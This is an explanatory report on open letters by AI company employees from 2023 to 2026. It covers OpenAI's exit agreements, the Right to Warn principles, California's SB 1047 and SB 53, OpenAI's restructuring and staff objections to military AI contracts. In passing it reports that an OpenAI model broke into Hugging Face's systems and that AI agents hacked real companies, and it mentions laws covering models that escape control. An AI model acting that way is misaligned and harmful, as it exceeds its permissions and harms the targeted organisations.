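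This is a good reply to the claim that the companies invented the risk. It is weaker evidence of why the executives signed or what they gained, because a warning can be sincere and also good for business. The DeepMind founders' support for AI safety research in 2015, long before their company had a chatbot to promote, is evidence of sincerity. Meta's absence in 2023 is harder to interpret. If talk of extinction were simply good marketing, Meta should have wanted to join in. LeCun publicly rejected the idea of extinction risk, which suggests that beliefs made a difference, but Meta was also giving its models away and had more to lose from strict rules on who could release them.

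Executives' motives would be easier to judge if they had signed a statement that would soon cost their own companies money. The pause letter was such a statement, and none of the three lab leaders signed it. They may have had a respectable reason, because a company that paused while its rivals continued would lose its lead without making anyone much safer.

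## The Right to Warn letter, June 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024 and signed by 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, criticised AI companies and called on them to let employees speak openly about the technology's risks. It followed a dispute over what OpenAI allowed its former employees to say. Only four current OpenAI employees signed, all anonymously, whereas 747 had signed a letter seven months earlier to bring back their chief executive.

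### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, in a report that Willison (2024) quotes. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely worth millions of dollars. According to Business Insider, a Californian employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual".

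Several safety researchers were leaving OpenAI that spring. William Saunders, who worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in February and replied "no comment" when asked why. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and left by 18 April. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although his equity made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the equity at nearly $2 million. Sutskever and Leike, who led Saunders's team, announced their departures in the same week as Piper's report.

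Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Vox then published company documents that set out the threat. Altman had signed one of them in April 2023, though this does not prove that he had read the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew.

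On 23 May OpenAI gave way and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its standard exit papers, and that it would drop the ban on criticism from those papers. NBC Los Angeles reported that it also released former employees from existing bans, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. A contributor to *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that people OpenAI had not released would be unable to say so.

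Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the equity he had been ready to lose. OpenAI made this concession because of press reports, leaked documents, complaints from staff and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the exit agreement, which left him freer than most to talk about its terms. The Right to Warn letter appeared 12 days later, so it cannot have caused the concession.

### The four principles

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but are only weakly obliged to share this information with governments. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies in general, not only their own employers, to commit to four principles.

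1. *No bans on criticism.* Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish critics through their vested equity. They would have to rewrite their contracts and release people who had already signed. OpenAI had just done most of this, but the principle has no exception for mutual agreements.
2. *An anonymous way to raise concerns.* Current and former staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation through a "verifiably anonymous" process. A company would need a system that hides the sender's identity even from the company, and it would have to accept an outside body that receives reports about it. An ordinary hotline to the legal department would not be enough.
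3. *Open criticism.* Staff could also take their concerns to the public, provided that they protected trade secrets. A company would have to decide which information is really secret. This is difficult because a failed safety test, for example, can be both evidence of danger and commercially sensitive.
4. *No retaliation for disclosure as a last resort.* Companies would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. Until then they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

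The last principle is the most demanding, because a company would have to stop enforcing its own confidentiality agreements in some cases. The letter doesn't define when a process has failed or specify who decides. A company could reasonably worry that an employee who had simply lost an argument would publish its secrets. But it could reduce that risk by building a process that employees trusted, which the principle was presumably meant to encourage.

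### Thirteen signatories, six without names

| Employer and status | Named | Anonymous | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The five named signatories from OpenAI were Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who still worked there, was the only person to sign by name against the interests of a current employer. None of the seven was an executive. The letter does not explain how the organisers checked the anonymous signatories' employment. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so the four signatories who still worked there were about 0.5% of the workforce, or less if the company had grown since.

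Most of the people willing to give their names were former employees, who had less to lose. OpenAI could not fire them, and since 23 May most of them had known that they would not lose their equity for criticising the company. Current employees still risked their salaries and careers, and the letter mentions a fear of "various forms of retaliation". California's general whistleblower law would have helped them little, because it protected reports of illegal conduct to the authorities or to managers, not public warnings about risks that broke no law. Two of the former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous, perhaps because they had mutual agreements that were still in force or new employers who would have disapproved.

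Nanda's position was different because the scandal concerned OpenAI's contracts, not DeepMind's. But Sofia Liguori's employment agreement later showed that DeepMind had used such terms too.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the world's best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter. Their support made it harder to dismiss the signatories as a few disgruntled former employees, though none of the three could confirm from the inside what was happening at OpenAI.

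### Too few details

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories had offered very little evidence. Kokotajlo made one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times interview. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer expected people who already feared AI to find the letter reassuring, and sceptics to see another warning without proof.

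As Platformer acknowledged, the signatories had explained in the letter that their confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. OpenAI had withdrawn its ban on criticism but not its ban on revealing confidential information. Kokotajlo could say the company was "recklessly racing", but he could not safely publish the documents or test results that might have proved it.

This is a good reply to Platformer's first complaint. Outsiders could not tell whether the signatories had alarming evidence they had to keep secret or no such evidence, and their proposed reforms would have made it possible to find out. The case for those reforms also did not depend on any particular scandal. But Platformer also complained that letters like this one barely describe what safe development would look like in practice. Confidentiality doesn't explain that omission, since people can propose a testing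 standard without using a company's secrets.

### What the companies changed

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to existing measures, including an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included members of its board. According to OpenAI (2026), the hotline dates from April 2024, before both the letter and the Vox report.

In October 2024 the company published its policy on raising concerns. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, links this to the revelations about exit agreements. The letter may have added to the pressure, but it came so soon after those revelations that it is unclear from the timing whether it had an effect of its own. Other companies moved more slowly. In November 2025 Anthropic was still publicly offering only a description of its main reporting channels, although it had given more detail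 in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

Drew reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI expanded its whistleblower policy in January 2026, after Anthropic had taken similar steps. Under the revised policy, staff and contractors may raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm, even if nobody has broken a law. They can do so anonymously, and they may go to a regulator or to Congress without telling OpenAI first. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI and a group of experts had evaluated the previous version and shared their findings with OpenAI's leaders.

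OpenAI's policy still falls well short of the four principles. Safety concerns go to the company's compliance team, which decides whether to pass them to senior leaders or the board, and the policy does not provide for an independent organisation. It gives staff no general right to speak to the public, and it lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The closest provision to the fourth principle is in an appendix for EU countries, where people may have protection for going public if the authorities failed to act on a report or if danger is imminent. OpenAI included this because of a 2019 EU directive, not because of the letter.

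It is also hard to tell whether an employer has kept a written promise not to retaliate, because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. OpenAI and three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 also disagree about why they were dismissed.

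### Regulators and new laws

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They said the company's agreements could penalise employees for talking to federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. No outcome appears to have become public. The complaint came six weeks after the letter. The whistleblowers accused OpenAI of breaking existing law, whereas the letter's signatories mainly argued that existing law did not cover the risks they feared.

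California partly filled that gap with SB 53, which its governor signed in September 2025 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. The law took effect in January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that companies covered by the law may not use contracts or policies to stop employees from reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the law.

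The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. It is unclear whether this group includes only a few safety specialists or, say, everyone who works on information security.

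The risk must also be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must involve a model that helps with weapons such as biological ones, carries out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

SB 53 makes part of the letter's second principle compulsory for developers with revenue above $500 million. They must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform the board every quarter. In January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the law's thresholds for both revenue and computing power. Its revised policy appeared that month and mentions SB 53, so the law is a more likely immediate cause of the revision than the letter,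 published 19 months earlier.

SB 53 does not explicitly protect people who go to the press, and legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier AI company. A lawsuit could cost the company much more, because employees can claim damages and the law shifts the burden of proof towards the employer. That shift should help employees when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal.

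A bill in Congress would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It covers reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

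In 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body, and they find it unclear whether current federal law would have protected that person. SB 53 probably would not have, unless the employee had reason to expect $1 billion in damage or could point to a broken rule. Under Grassley's bill, the employee would need to show only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific.

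Legisletter found in June 2026 that the bill had not moved since its referral to a Senate committee. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The amendment contained nearly identical protections and extended them to contractors. Congress had not adopted it by late August. Grassley's original bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

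Some evidence suggests that AI company staff influenced both measures. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes SB 53's protections as a response to concerns that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies had raised. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, gives restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. Both measures also protect some warnings about dangers that are not illegal, as the signatories had wanted.

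But the letter was only one source of that idea. For decades, federal law had protected government employees who reported "substantial and specific" dangers, and outside groups sponsored SB 53 and lobbied for Grassley's bill. Grassley's stated reason also points more directly to the exit agreements than to the letter. The public learned about those agreements through Vox, leaked documents and people who had left OpenAI, and the scandal would probably have interested legislators even without the letter. The 13 signatories' more distinctive contribution was to explain why ending the bans on criticism would not be enough.

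## Staff and company letters on SB 1047 and OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 and 2025

The Right to Warn signatories had asked AI companies to change their own rules. Three months later, in September 2024, some of them joined current staff in supporting SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI had written against the bill, and Anthropic's chief executive had written a cautious letter in its favour. The governor vetoed it. The following spring, ten former OpenAI employees signed a letter asking two state attorneys general to stop the company from removing its nonprofit's control. They were less than a tenth as many as the staff who had signed in support of SB 1047, but they got part of what they wanted.

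### The bill and two company letters

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 for models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California State Assembly, developers of these models would have had to assess each model's risks, put reasonable safeguards in place and submit to outside audits. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would also have needed a way to turn their models off, and that the state attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee these models, and it included protections for whistleblowers.

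One California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 1047 opens with paragraphs from the Right to Warn letter and presents the bill as a way to strengthen the companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The letter's 13 signatories did not prompt the bill, which Wiener had introduced months earlier, but they gave lawmakers an argument for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters on 21 August 2024. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, addressed its letter (OpenAI, 2024) to Wiener and sent a copy to the governor, Gavin Newsom. Kwon argued that the federal government should handle biological weapons and similar dangers because they were matters of national security, and that states would compete with it for scarce experts. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI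 safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That was nearly right, as Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing safety protocols but not to the protocols themselves.

Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom for Anthropic (2024). Several weeks earlier, the company had offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it, and legislators had adopted many of its suggestions. For example, they had dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Amodei now thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he added that Anthropic was "not certain of this" and did not ask Newsom to sign. He liked the requirement that companies have safety protocols and be honest about them, and he thought that linking their liability to the quality of those protocols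 would encourage good ones. He was less happy with the rules on audits, and he thought the whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse.

### The staff statement

On 9 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. The signatories warned that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons and help them attack critical infrastructure. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and guard against them.

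Kwon had argued that the federal government, not California, should set the rules. AI engineers have no special expertise on that question, though they are well placed to judge whether testing is feasible, which Kwon had not disputed.

At least 37 of the 113 signatories, about a third, were publicly disagreeing with their current employer. Google DeepMind employed 19 of them, OpenAI 15 and Meta three, and all three companies opposed the bill. The 15 at OpenAI were no more than 2% of its workforce, even if the company had not grown since the previous November. Tech.co mentions anonymous signatories separately, so the 15 apparently gave their names, which no current OpenAI employee had done for the Right to Warn letter. Supporting a bill may have felt safer than criticising the company, or the end of the exit agreements may have made people less afraid.

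The most senior signatories came from companies whose leaders did not oppose the bill. They included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, also supported the bill. Nobody has reported that an executive of OpenAI, Google or Meta signed.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it singled out models by their cost and size rather than their risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting.

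In his veto message, Newsom mentioned neither the staff statement nor the company letters, and he did not adopt either side's reasoning. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that he disagreed with those who saw no role for California in the national security implications of AI. He shared the staff's concern and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His own main objection was to the bill's focus on large developers. Kwon had not raised this objection, and Amodei had seen that focus as a reason the bill would do little harm to innovation.

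Newsom's published objection to singling out the largest developers probably did not settle the matter by itself, since a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies mainly to them. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about holding back innovation. Kwon had made a similar point, but so had Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress, whom Kwon cited. Axios also lists San Francisco's mayor and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce among the opponents. If OpenAI's letter influenced Newsom, it was probably as one part of this opposition, which had more political weight than 113 AI workers.

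After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on a new law, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, formerly Google Cloud's chief scientist for AI. The group recommended more transparency about safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based SB 53 on its findings. According to a coalition letter published by Encode (2025), the bill requires large developers to write, publish and follow safety protocols but does not prescribe technical standards. Unlike SB 1047, it does not prohibit companies from releasing a dangerous model.

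KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, while large business and technology groups still opposed it. The bill fits part of what Amodei proposed in 2024, when he put transparent safety practices first among three essentials for regulation. But he also warned that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak protocols and risk only public disapproval. He wanted stronger incentives too, such as liability for catastrophes, and SB 53 has much less of that than SB 1047 had.

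Anthropic therefore obtained amendments in 2024 and a law close to its first priority in 2025. The staff statement had no comparable result, but it came too late to change the bill's text and could only affect Newsom's decision. Other states have since passed similar laws, despite OpenAI's preference for federal rules. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three of these laws called recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies "a warning shot to us all".

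### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a company, set up in 2019, that capped its investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must balance a stated public goal against shareholders' financial interests. The corporation would run OpenAI, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that its unusual structure made it harder to attract investors and staff because its competitors could offer ordinary shares. Some recent investors could also demand their money back with interest if OpenAI failed to simplify its finances.

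The attorneys general of Delaware and California, both elected officials, could object to OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan had emerged.

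Twelve former OpenAI employees first turned to a court, asking on 11 April 2025 to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed it for them. Their central claim was that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*). They also wrote that this role had been essential in attracting people who cared about safety, according to The Decoder. The judge rejected the brief because it offered factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before the court.

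The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), dated 17 April, went to Jennings and to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 signatories. Ten had worked at OpenAI, and the others included three Nobel laureates, several law professors and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's Ethical AI team. The lead signatory, Page Hedley, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018. The Associated Press's *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* quotes him as worrying about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created".

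The signatories relied heavily on OpenAI's own words. In May 2023, Altman had told Congress that safeguards such as nonprofit control, capped profits and a mostly independent board kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The signatories suggested 13 questions for the attorneys general to ask OpenAI, including what had changed since that testimony. They also argued that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, and compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

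They replied to OpenAI's argument about competition by writing that its structure was supposed to put it at a competitive disadvantage. Beating other companies would serve OpenAI's mission only if the world were better off with OpenAI in front, and its duty to the public was the main reason to think so. This is a strong argument for keeping the duty, but it is weaker as an argument that OpenAI could raise enough money without changing anything, because a nonprofit gains little from controlling a company that has fallen far behind.

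### OpenAI's change of plan

On 5 May, 18 days after the date of the letter, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings had a reason to give herself credit, but her office had been examining the plan for six months before former employees wrote to her. Musk was also suing OpenAI, and a separate group of nonprofits and labour leaders had petitioned Bonta on 9 April. In February, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. So OpenAI may have been moving towards some form of nonprofit control before the letter.

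The signatories did not think the announcement settled the matter. On 12 May, Not for Private Gain (2025) sent a second letter, in which five authors, including Hedley, explained why "control" might mean little. If the nonprofit's only power was to choose the new company's directors, those directors would still have to weigh profit against the mission. Only large shareholders could sue them for neglecting the mission, and no reported case showed that any had done so since Delaware created this kind of company more than a decade earlier. The five authors asked that the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, give the mission priority, and that the nonprofit have enough power to enforce this, including the power to dismiss directors and executives.

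OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after agreeing to terms with both attorneys general. The table below compares the April letter's main demands with those terms and with the new company's structure.

| Demand, April 2025 | Outcome, October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| The mission comes before profit | Only in decisions on safety and security |
| The attorneys general can enforce this | Yes, but through a nonprofit with less control than before |
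| Profits stay capped, with the excess going to the public | Caps removed; the nonprofit holds 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and may receive more shares |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Kept among the company's principles, but not in its certificate of incorporation |
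| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not granted |
| Most directors have no financial interest in the company | Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who counts as independent |
| Any director who undermined the integrity of the board's decision goes | Not among the terms |

The signatories failed to get the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, but they did better on safety. The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can also stop the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee already had that power, but the agreement prevented OpenAI from removing it in the restructuring without the attorney general knowing.

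Bonta also obtained things that the signatories had not requested, including annual public reports on the mission, regular meetings with executives, and a commitment to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California. The headquarters commitment matters to a Californian politician but has no obvious benefit for humanity as a whole.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the organisers of Not for Private Gain, described the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal. The organisers' main worry was that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would be supervising themselves. They also noted that the nonprofit would receive its extra shares only if the company's share price rose at least tenfold within 15 years, which could lead its directors to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

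Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Contrary to his account, the nonprofit's board did try to do so in 2023 by dismissing Altman, but it failed, which supports his view that its control was illusory.

The best evidence that the letters influenced the terms is the wording of the safety duty. The May letter asked for the mission's priority to go into the certificate of incorporation, and in October it did, though only for safety and security. A lawyer in Jennings's office also called OpenAI's charter, which contains the promise to stop competing, "one of the key concessions that we got". The signatories had asked OpenAI to keep that promise. But Jennings had hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and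 they could have thought of both points themselves. Nobody can yet say whether the terms will last, since they will not be two years old until October 2027.

### Ten former employees and two attorneys general

The ten former employees offered the attorneys general little inside information about the plan. All had left OpenAI by the end of 2024, two by 2020, and the letter's footnotes cite laws, court filings, public statements and press reports. Lessig and the other law professors could have made most of the same arguments without them. But the former employees attracted attention, and both Fortune and the Associated Press put them in the headline, ahead of the Nobel laureates.

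The twelve who submitted the court brief could also speak about the promises that had drawn them to OpenAI, and could say that nonprofit control had mattered to people like them. That is relevant to a charity regulator because it bears on whether the charity got its staff's help by promising something it now meant to withdraw.

Current employees could have given the same evidence and would have known more about the plan. But they would have risked their jobs, and many had money at stake. The old structure capped employees' profits as well as investors', and OpenAI presented ordinary shares as a way to keep its staff. Any former employees who still held a stake would have been arguing against their own financial interests, which makes their objection more credible.

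However, some people signed more than one of these documents. All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition* lists the twelve people behind the brief. Five of them also signed the April letter, so the two documents represent 17 former employees, not 22. Daniel Kokotajlo signed both, as well as the Right to Warn letter and the SB 1047 statement. An official could fairly wonder whether these people spoke for a larger group of former staff or only for themselves.

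The number of signatures matters less to an attorney general than to a governor. Newsom could sign or veto SB 1047 for almost any reason, so supporters had to outweigh opponents politically, and more signatures might have helped. Jennings and Bonta had to decide whether a charity was keeping to its legal purpose, and more signatures don't make a sound legal argument on that question more useful. The attorneys general could also make OpenAI respond. Jennings set conditions before agreeing not to object, and a long dispute would have been expensive for a company whose investors could ask for their money back.

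OpenAI took its critics' appeals to the regulators seriously. On 15 May 2025 it answered the nonprofits and labour leaders in a formal letter to Bonta, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which it accused them of "serious misconceptions". In April 2026 OpenAI sought the regulators' help itself, when Kwon wrote to Bonta and Jennings urging them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

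## Google and OpenAI staff on military AI, 2026

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive refused. In February 2026, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their own leaders to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. AI company staff had asked public officials to restrain their employers in 2024 and 2025, but this time they asked their employers to resist the US government. Google's chief scientist also backed Anthropic in court. Google and OpenAI still made deals with the Pentagon, OpenAI within hours after the government punished Anthropic and Google two months later.

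### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was already working for the Pentagon under a $200 million contract signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its Claude Gov was the only large language model in successful use on classified networks, according to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute using a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

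The government had threatened either to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its model, Claude. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to military systems and the second treated it as essential to the military. A defence official said of Anthropic that "we need them and we need them now" (Lee, 2026).

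The administration chose the label, and Hegseth made it formal on 3 March. Three days later, his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the government had previously applied this label only to foreign companies.

The two sides disagreed about who should set limits where the law sets none. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not veto a government's lawful decisions. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued the opposite to his colleagues. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argued that legislators wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind, so "lawful" uses could include autonomous weapons and AI analysis of data on the whole population.

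### We Will Not Be Divided

The staff letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, appeared on 26 February, the day Anthropic refused. The signatories asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people autonomously without human oversight. They did not threaten to resign.

They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies through "fear that the other will give in", and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If OpenAI's leaders expected Google to accept the Pentagon's terms, refusing would lose OpenAI a customer without restraining the military. If each company knew that the other would hold out, refusing would carry less risk and do more to restrain the military. But employees could reveal only their own position, not their leaders', and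 Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms that week.

The organisers said they had no connection with any AI company or political group. They checked that every signatory worked for one of the two companies and let people withhold their names. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that about half of the 450 signatories at that point were anonymous. Signatories had reason to be careful, because US labour law gives only weak protection to protests about how customers use a product.

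Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported just over 200 signatures on the first evening. By 28 February, 573 current employees of Google and 93 of OpenAI had signed, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Nolan put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at nearly 1,000.

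Google employees made up six-sevenths of the signatories on 28 February, but a much smaller share of Google's staff signed than of OpenAI's. Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Lee, so 0.3% of its staff signed. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, according to press reports that March, so 2.1% signed. Axios estimated that OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, which would put its share above 0.9%. Google's figure understates support for the letter among its AI researchers, since most of its employees do other work. Both shares are far below the 5% or 6% of Google staff who signed against Project Maven in 2018 and the 97% of OpenAI staff who signed in support of Sam Altman in 2023.

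### OpenAI's contract

On 27 February, Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that day, hours after the administration blacklisted Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes parts of the contract. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", a permission Anthropic had refused to give. But the models may not control autonomous weapons on their own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". They also may not carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, a limit that the contract ties to existing surveillance law.

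Altman's memo was therefore accurate only in that OpenAI's limits covered the same subjects as Anthropic's. Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses even if the law allowed them, while the first version of OpenAI's contract mostly ruled out what the law or the Pentagon's own policy already prohibited.

OpenAI argued that its agreement nevertheless had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety systems, and involve security-cleared employees. It could end the contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI also said it had wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies, had asked for its terms to be available to all of them, and had told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label.

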